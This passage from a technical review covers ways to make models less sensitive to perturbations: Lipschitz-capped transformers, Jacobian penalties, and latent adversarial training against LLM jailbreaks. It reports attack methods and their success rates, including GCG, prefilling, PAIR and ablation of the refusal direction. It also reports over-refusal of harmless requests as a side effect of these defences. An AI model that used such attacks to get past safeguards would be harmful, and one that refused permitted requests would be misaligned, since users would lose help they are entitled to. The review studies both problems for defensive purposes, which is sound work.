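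The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. The recent optimiser Muon makes updates whose spectral norm can't exceed the learning rate η, so the researchers can calculate the α that exactly offsets the largest possible growth. With Muon, even ordinary weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, keeps their norm below 1/λ, because at that size the decay cancels the largest possible update. AdamW, the usual optimiser, doesn't guarantee this limit. Across about 2,400 small training runs, Muon gave lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

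### Combining the bounds

A bound on the whole network's sensitivity can be calculated from the bounds on its parts. Bounds multiply when one function feeds into another and add when two functions are added. If the network up to some point has a bound of L and the next block has a bound of K, a residual connection that gives the block's output weight α and its input weight 1 − α produces a new bound of (1 − α)L + αLK.

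For example, suppose α = 1/2 and two successive blocks each have a constant of 5. The bound is 3 after the first connection and 9 after the second. Suppose also that the activations have two entries. The first block multiplies the first entry by 5 and sets the second to zero, and the second block does the reverse. The first connection then multiplies the entries by 3 and 0.5, and the second multiplies them by 0.5 and 3. Together they multiply every perturbation by exactly 1.5, although the bound is 9. With 24 connections alternating in this way, the true constant is about 130 and the bound is about 280 billion.

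Once activations can exceed an RMS of 1, the bound for attention has to include the maximum size of the values multiplied by the maximum size of the queries or keys, whichever is larger. Newhouse and colleagues therefore first calculate how large the activations could become at every layer, then use those sizes to bound the gain. Any overestimate of the activations is squared in the final bound, once for every attention block.

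### What the limit cost

The limit hurt performance only slightly on an easy task. A transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text, predicted the next character correctly 60% of the time with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Their best model reached a loss of 1.20 with a bound of about 6.

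The same approach worked much less well on internet text. The table shows transformers with 145 million parameters, which predicted whole tokens. LipsFormer is an earlier design that limits the Lipschitz constant through its architecture but does not cap the weights during training.

| Model | Weight cap | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Perplexity | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
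| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 27 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 62 | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 156 | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 35 | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 27 | 160 |

With a bound of 10, the model was little more than half as accurate as the baseline. Raising the weight cap to 16 matched the baseline's accuracy, but training then took four times as much text as the baseline. The baseline was a demanding comparison because it came from a competition to train this kind of model as quickly as possible.

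Even the bound of 10 guarantees very little about text. It limits the RMS change over all of the roughly 50,000 logits in a model like this, but the gap between two particular logits can change by up to about 316 times that amount. A margin of 2 is therefore guaranteed to survive only if the embeddings change by an RMS of less than about 0.0006. The embeddings have an RMS of 1, and swapping one token for another typically changes an embedding by about 1.4.

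The clearest gain was in training stability. Large transformers usually need several kinds of normalisation to keep activations and attention scores from growing too large. The capped models trained without any of them, while the same architecture without caps failed. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that the small activations could also allow low-precision arithmetic, which takes less compute.

### Why 10²⁶⁴ says little about sensitivity

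This model predicted text as well as the baseline, even though it did most of its matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic. If it had really amplified perturbations by a factor of 10²⁶⁴, the rounding errors alone would have turned its output into noise.

If every matrix is at its cap of 16, a rough calculation with the composition rules gives a bound of about 10²⁷⁴, close to the published figure. The 12 feed-forward blocks contribute a factor of only about 10¹². Almost all of the rest comes from attention and the assumed size of its inputs. By the same rules, the activations could reach an RMS of about 10²⁰ by the last layer, but in a batch of 393,000 tokens the largest single entry was 160.

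Using 160 for every layer's activations would reduce the estimate to about 10¹⁰⁶. That is still absurdly high, mainly because the rules assume that every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can. The layers of the language models that Fernando and Guitchounts measured don't do this.

We therefore can't use the bound to determine whether the capped model is more or less sensitive than the baseline, which has no finite bound. We can't infer this from the smaller activations either, since a network can have small activations and a high gain. Comparing measured Jacobians of both models would be better, but Newhouse and colleagues report no such measurements for their transformers.

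The researchers also did not attack the transformers. They ran their adversarial test on two small fully connected image classifiers, with sensitivity bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, that both labelled about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. On 2,000 attacked test images, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more gradually as the perturbations grew. This is consistent with the idea that limiting gain helps, but the test compared only one pair of networks, which also differed in their optimisers. It provides no evidence about jailbreaks or adversarial suffixes.

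### A tighter bound for attention

A bound can be much tighter if it uses the attention weights that a model actually computes for an input. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived such a bound for the Jacobian J of one attention head:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · max‖M(p)‖).

All norms are spectral norms. X contains the input activations, W_V is the matrix that produces the values, and A combines the query and key matrices. P is the matrix of attention weights, with one row p for each token, and M(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ measures how easily that row's weights shift. The maximum is over all rows.

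If the two largest weights in a row are p₁ and p₂, the norm of M(p) is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). Attention is most sensitive when it is split evenly between two tokens, where this bound is 0.5. The bound falls to 0.02 when the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, and to 0.005 when attention is spread evenly over 196 tokens.

In a large vision transformer, this estimate of the norm of M(p) was off by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the best earlier formula. The bound on the whole head was also tighter than previous bounds, on average over 5,000 ImageNet images. But it can grow faster with the number of tokens than one of the older bounds, and these tests used only 196 tokens, fewer than language models usually process.

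Yudin and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a penalty on this sensitivity, which considerably reduced the measured norm of the model's Jacobian. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 2/255.

| Training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 27.5% | 2.1% |
| Stronger penalty | 88.8% | 32.6% | 3.6% |
| More flexible penalty | 91.1% | 30.3% | 2.5% |

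The lower gain did little to make the models secure, as AutoAttack still defeated them on almost every image. Gradient masking may explain some of the larger improvement against PGD. The penalty drives attention towards extremes where M(p) is close to zero, so less of the gradient an attacker follows passes through the attention weights.

### What a limited transformer can represent

The poor accuracy at a bound of 10 could mean that predicting language requires high gain, or only that this design and training method make poor use of limited gain. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) proves a result relevant to the second possibility.

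In their transformer, an attention layer subtracts a weighted average from the activation x of the token being processed:

x − η Σ wᵢ A yᵢ.

Here the yᵢ are the context tokens' activations, A is a learned matrix, and the weights wᵢ come from a softmax over the dot products of x with A yᵢ. Because A determines both the scores and the values, the update is a step of gradient descent on a convex function. Such a step never moves two activations further apart if η is at most 2 divided by the largest squared length that A y can have.

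The theorem concerns functions that take a token and its context and return a single number. Suppose such a function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to the token and at most C with respect to the context, where the designer can choose any C. Then some transformer of this type obeys the same two limits and approximates the function as closely as desired for all inputs in a bounded region.

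Language prediction may not satisfy a useful limit. The theorem treats the context as a distribution of tokens and measures a change by how far the tokens move on average. Replacing one token among 1,000 can therefore alter the output by at most C/1,000 times the distance that token moved. But one "not" can reverse the meaning of a long instruction. A model that responds properly to such words needs a large C, which also allows an attacker's small edits to change the output more.

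The theorem also does not establish how large the network must be or whether training would find it. Furuya and colleagues note that the permitted η depends on the possible activations at each layer, which are hard to estimate. They also leave open the case of several outputs, which includes language models because they have one output for each token in their vocabulary.

Part of the drop in performance may come from the training objective. Shrinking all the logits lowers the Lipschitz constant without changing the model's decisions, but it also lowers the model's confidence, which the usual loss penalizes. Lipschitz image models adjust for this with a temperature that rescales the logits during training. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) used the temperature to control the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Newhouse and colleagues thought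 that adjusting the temperature might help their transformers but did not try it.

### Larger models

In 2026, several groups trained larger language models with hard limits on the size of their weights. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) fixed spectral norms and included models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. MuonH instead keeps the Frobenius norm of each matrix constant, as *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) explains. *MuonGS* (2026) reports that MuonH outperforms Muon with weight decay in typical training runs.

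Limits on weights evidently need not reduce capability, but these methods do not necessarily limit the model's gain. The models in *MuonGS*, for example, normalise their activations, queries and keys. If normalisation follows a matrix, doubling every entry in the matrix leaves the result essentially unchanged, so a cap on the matrix's norm hardly restricts what the network can compute. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) also argues that repeated spectral normalisation requires too much computation at the scale of large language models, and controls the size of the updates instead.

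Image classifiers provide better evidence of what large models lose under a strict limit. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained models with up to 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Instead of using attention, each block shifts some of the features to neighbouring positions in the image and applies orthogonal weight matrices. Neither step changes the length of any perturbation, so the composed bound is much tighter than in Newhouse and colleagues' transformers.

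The table gives ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly and provably still would after any perturbation up to the stated Euclidean length.

| Dataset | Parameters | Perturbation length | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
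| CIFAR-10, with synthetic training images | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for longer perturbations | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the limit now lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly, judging by the 94.3% that Liang and Huang's unprotected ResNet-18 reached. On ImageNet the loss is still large, and training for perturbations seven times as long lowered accuracy by a further 16 percentage points. The guarantees also cover only tiny perturbations. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture, changes each number by about two-thirds of one brightness step out of 255.

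On a 400-category subset of ImageNet, making the layers four times as wide raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy for perturbations of length 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 32 to 128 layers helped much less. The improvement over earlier methods at length 36/255 depends on which training data the earlier methods used. The best previous model had a certified accuracy of 37.6% when trained on the same data, but 40.7% with extra synthetic images.

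Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. For a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1, no change smaller than 0.24 could alter the image's label. They know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. For text, they describe a method that certifies robustness to a number of edits rather than to a distance between embeddings.

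They also warn that a guarantee proved for exact arithmetic can fail in software. The usual way to estimate a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the network look more robust than it is. In one demonstration, flaws in a published certification program led it to certify 98.42% of a set of digit images as robust at a distance within which attacks succeeded. When applying spectral normalisation, Newhouse and colleagues stopped their estimate after two iterations, and the weight norms exceeded the intended cap by around 10%. LipNeXt trains in low precision, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the arithmetic in both training and certification.

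## Training on perturbed activations and penalising the Jacobian

Developers can also lower a model's sensitivity without a hard Lipschitz limit. They can add a term to the training loss that grows with the Jacobian's norm, much like the exponent penalty for neural ODEs. Or they can perturb the model's activations during training and train it to behave well despite the perturbations. Neither method guarantees anything, but both seem to reduce capability far less than a strict limit does. Few studies measured amplification, so it is less clear that these methods work by reducing it.

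### Estimating the Jacobian penalty

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trained image classifiers to minimise

ordinary loss + (λ/2) × the average of ‖J(x)‖_F² over a batch of images,

where J(x) is the Jacobian from the pixels to the logits and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An exact calculation needs one backward pass per category, which is slow for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet and hopeless for a language model's vocabulary. They therefore used a random vector v of length 1, with one entry for each of the C categories, and the identity

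‖J‖_F² = C × the average of ‖vᵀJ‖² over all such v.

A single backward pass gives vᵀJ, the gradient of one random mixture of the logits. For example, if J has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), its squared norm is 10. The gradient's squared norm is 9 for a mixture containing only the first logit and 1 for a mixture containing only the second. The average over all mixtures is 5, and multiplying it by C = 2 gives 10.

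An estimate from one random vector has a standard deviation of up to 1.4 times the true value, whatever the number of categories. Averaging over a batch reduces this to about 14% for 100 images with similar Jacobian norms. The penalty increased the computation needed for training by a factor of about 1.3 for a small digit classifier and about 2 for a ResNet-18. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already found that a single projection was as accurate as the full calculation, and that penalising the logits worked slightly better than penalising the probabilities. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* instead uses random vectors in the input space, perpendicular to the input, so that the penalty excludes sensitivity along the input's own direction.

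On handwritten digits, the penalty cut the Jacobian's norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy went from 98.9% to 99.0%. Ordinary weight decay reduced the norm to 4.6, with an accuracy of 99.2%. Much of the unpenalised network's gain was evidently unnecessary for this task.

Hoffman and colleagues report that the penalty made classifiers more robust to random and adversarial perturbations. But a network can also lower the penalty by shrinking all its logits, which shrinks the margins too, so a Jacobian norm 30 times smaller doesn't mean an attack has to be 30 times larger.

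The penalty also acts on the Frobenius norm, while an attacker uses the most amplified direction, whose gain is the spectral norm. With ten categories this matters little, because the Frobenius norm is at most √10 (about 3.2) times the spectral norm. For a Jacobian between two activation vectors with 4,096 entries each, the ratio can reach 64, so a penalty could remove most of the average gain and leave the gain in one dangerous direction almost unchanged.

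### Training against the worst perturbation

In latent adversarial training, an attacker searches, for each training example, for the perturbation δ of the activation h that most increases the loss, with the length of δ at most ε. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation.

If ε is small, the worst δ points along g, the gradient of the loss with respect to h, and adds about ε‖g‖ to the loss. The method then acts as a penalty on the gradient's norm. Unlike the Jacobian penalty, it penalises gain only when that gain makes the desired answer less likely, which may be one reason it does little harm to other abilities. If ε is larger, the gradient changes as δ grows, so the attacker has to search for the worst δ in several steps.

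Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker the more specific goal of making the model produce a particular harmful answer. They perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, only at the prompt tokens and with a separate limit for each layer. They combined this with perturbations of the embeddings and with ordinary refusal training, which raises the probability of refusals and lowers that of harmful answers. To preserve the model's other abilities, they also penalised changes to its predictions on harmless conversations.

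The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the start of the model's reply.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training only | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
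| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Training compute, relative to refusal training | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Refusal training alone achieved most of the reduction in the success rates of prefilling and GCG attacks. Adversarial training then at least halved the remaining success rates, but lowered MMLU scores by about 2.5 points. The last column combines two kinds of perturbation, so it doesn't show how much the residual-stream perturbations contributed. The true success rates may also be lower than those in the table, because in some cases the researchers estimated that most of the attacks their automatic judge counted as successes had failed.

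The clearest advantage of latent adversarial training was that it needed far less computation than R2D2, an earlier defence that ran GCG searches during training. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through Llama-2-7B as refusal training did. Latent adversarial training needed nine times as many and did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. The researchers could still jailbreak their trained Llama-3 by hand.

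### New attacks and excessive refusals

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested an attack not used in training. They removed the refusal direction from each model's activations at every layer and token, then sent each model 520 harmful requests. The original Llama-2-7B refused 20.4% of them, a version with latent adversarial training at layer 4 refused 16.9%, and a version trained on perturbed embeddings refused 38.1%.

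The difference between the first two figures is small enough that it could be chance, so the latent training gave no visible protection here. It may have made attacks easier in another way. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. The refusal direction taken from the latent-trained model was also the most effective one to remove from the other two models. The targeted form of the training might do better, since Abbas and colleagues used the older, untargeted form, which Sheshadri and colleagues had found much weaker against some attacks.

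Adversarial training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tested versions of Llama-3-8B on such requests and found a refusal rate of 28.5% after latent adversarial training, compared with 39.5% after refusal training alone. It gives no rate for the original model, which may already have refused some of these requests. The 28.5% rate is hard to reconcile with the 99.8% compliance in the table above, but two differences between the tests could explain the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues used harmless requests that the original model always answered, and they counted refusals by matching phrases, while *Beyond Surface Alignment* also counted indirect refusals.

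Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, treat over-refusal as a common side effect of adversarial training and correct for it when the model runs. They argue that the training makes the model represent suspicious-sounding harmless requests more like harmful ones. A linear classifier at each layer detects such requests, and the method shifts their activations towards those of plainly harmless requests, just far enough that the classifier no longer flags them. They report a better balance between safety and usefulness than earlier defences across five kinds of jailbreak. However, they train the classifier only to tell suspicious-sounding harmless requests from plainly harmless ones, so a disguised harmful request might trigger the same shift and help the attacker.

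Work from 2026 has extended the approach but has not settled these questions. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes the training more efficient and advises against intervening in very late layers, but it tested language models used as classifiers, not ones that write open-ended answers. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses a more demanding test. It trains small attacker models by reinforcement learning against each combination of model and defence, so a defence can't succeed just because the attacker was designed for a different one.

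### Layer-wise adversarial patch training

Gu and colleagues, who broke safety-trained models by adding random vectors to their activations, also proposed a defence called layer-wise adversarial patch training. They used 60% of their successful attacks for training and kept the other 40% for testing. For each training example, they added a new random vector at the layer where the attack had succeeded and trained the model to give its original, safe answer. Training took only 20 steps.

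They then average the weights of the trained and original models. They give the trained model the largest share, up to 50%, that keeps accuracy on CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday reasoning) within five points of the original model's. The table shows this share and the results before and after the whole procedure. Attack success is averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its nearest neighbours. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

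| Model | Share of trained weights | Attack success | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 20% | 32% → 18% | 39% → 34% | 36% → 31% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 50% | 57% → 22% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 30% | 42% → 23% | 65% → 62% | 78% → 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruct | 50% | 29% → 9% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 20% | 40% → 19% | 41% → 50% | 68% → 66% |
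| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 10% | 35% → 28% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

Attack success fell in every model, and the most vulnerable layer moved, for instance from layer 27 to layer 14 in the base version of Qwen. On two other sets of harmful requests, attack success fell by 0.1 to 47 percentage points.

Gu and colleagues say that the method preserves general capabilities, but the CommonsenseQA scores aren't good evidence for this, because they chose the weights to keep those scores close to the original. In four of the six models, a 50% share must have lowered the score by more than five points. GSM8K is a fairer test, and scores on it fell in five models and rose by nine points in the sixth. If they used all 1,319 test problems, a fall of three points in one model could be chance, but falls in five of the six models suggest a small real loss.

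Gu and colleagues also tested the defended models only with random vectors of the same size as those used in training. They didn't test them with their own gradient-based attack, which was usually stronger, or train a comparison model on the same safe answers without perturbations. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, refusal training without perturbations provided most of the protection against two of the three attacks in the table, and the same may be true here.

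### World models and robots

In some systems, reducing sensitivity has improved ordinary performance as well as robustness. In *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025), Fang, Du and colleagues added a Jacobian penalty to DreamerV2, an agent that learns to predict the results of its actions and trains on those predictions. They estimated the penalty with a single random projection.

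The table gives the average reward on a simulated walking task. The last two rows are for models trained on perturbed images instead of with a penalty.

| Training | Normal images | Rotated by 20° | Noise on 50% of the image | Noise on 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 967 | 392 | 583 | 447 |
| Jacobian penalty | 967 | 424 | 726 | 685 |
| On rotated images | 860 | 695 | 348 | 257 |
| On partly noisy images | 847 | 287 | 768 | 188 |

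The penalty didn't lower the reward on normal images, and it helped against every perturbation in the table. Training on rotated images gave far better protection against rotation, but it lowered the reward on normal images by 11% and made the model more fragile to noise. The model trained on noise did best with 50% noise and worst of all with 75%. These results are a good reason to test patch-trained models with perturbations they weren't trained on.

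The penalty didn't always help. With noise on 25% of the image, the walker's reward was 883 with the penalty and 930 without it. A four-legged robot also did worse with the penalty when gravity was about 40% weaker than normal. The results for noise over the whole image are harder to trust, because an appendix table repeats the baseline scores from the partial-noise test.

The penalty also sped up learning when the model had to predict 100 steps ahead instead of 50. After 200,000 training steps, the reward was 936 with the better of two penalty strengths and 571 without a penalty, although the gap had nearly closed by 280,000. A world model takes its own predictions as input, so its errors compound. With a gain of 1.05 per step, an error grows about 11-fold over 50 steps and 130-fold over 100. Sensitivity to these errors is never useful, so the penalty can improve performance on the task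 itself.

*RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar penalty to a robot-control model that turns camera images and written instructions into actions. The training penalised both the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability and abrupt changes in behaviour between training updates. Success under five kinds of image perturbation averaged 82.5%, compared with 80.8% for the same kind of training without the penalties. With random noise added to the robot's actions, success was 54.8% with the penalties and 50.5% without them.

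These improvements are small, and they can't all be attributed to the Jacobian penalty because the method also added noise during training. To save memory, the researchers computed the penalty from the model's internal embeddings instead of the pixels, which leaves the gain of the image encoder unpenalised. Their main comparisons all involve perturbations, so they don't show whether the method worsens performance under normal conditions. The researchers didn't test the world models or the robots against perturbations optimised to make them fail.

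### Why the cost looks low

These methods may do little harm to performance because they mostly remove sensitivity the task never needed. The digit classifier's Jacobian norm fell by 97% with no loss of accuracy, which supports this explanation, as do the results for the world models. But both tasks are simple compared with language. A language model has to react strongly to some small changes, such as an added "not", and the transformers that Newhouse and colleagues trained under a strict limit lost nearly half their accuracy.

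The other explanation is that the benchmarks miss the loss. GSM8K and CommonsenseQA contain no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model could start refusing all such requests without scoring lower on either. Even a benchmark designed to detect over-refusal can miss the loss if the model was trained on it. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) examined circuit breakers, a related defence that disrupts a model's activations when it begins a harmful answer. The published models had been trained on XSTest, a standard over-refusal benchmark. When the researchers left XSTest out of the training data, compliance with its harmless requests dropped slightly for the Llama model and drastically for the Mistral model, whose learned defence was to produce gibberish.

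For the safety-trained language models, the second explanation has more support. Performance dropped on MMLU, GSM8K and tests of over-refusal, and the drops looked smallest on benchmarks that were easy or had been used to help select the model. A better test would use pairs of prompts that differ by a word or two but need different answers, such as a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. If training removed only useless sensitivity, the model should still tell them apart.

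### Lower gain or a larger margin

Even a real improvement in robustness may not come from lower gain. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with a margin of 2 and a gain (gradient norm) of 5, so that an attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.4. Halving the gain while keeping the margin at 2 doubles that length to 0.8. Raising the margin to 4 while keeping the gain at 5 has the same effect, and training that simply makes the model more likely to refuse would be expected to do this. If the same shift of 2 applies to a harmless request that the model used to answer with a margin of 1, the model now refuses it.

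Telling these apart requires measuring both gain and margin before and after training. Hoffman and colleagues measured the Jacobian's norm in their classifiers, and Yudin and colleagues measured it in vision transformers, where a much lower norm brought little security. Sheshadri and colleagues report attack success, benchmark scores and compute for their jailbreak experiments, but not gain. Gu and colleagues measured sensitivity as the likelihood of the original answer under perturbation, but they don't report it for the models they trained to resist perturbations.

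The three versions of Llama-3-8B in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment would suit such a comparison. If the adversarially trained version had a lower gradient norm than the version with only refusal training, and a similar margin, lower amplification would probably explain its extra robustness. If only the margin had grown, a developer might get the same protection from more refusal training, with the same risk of over-refusal.
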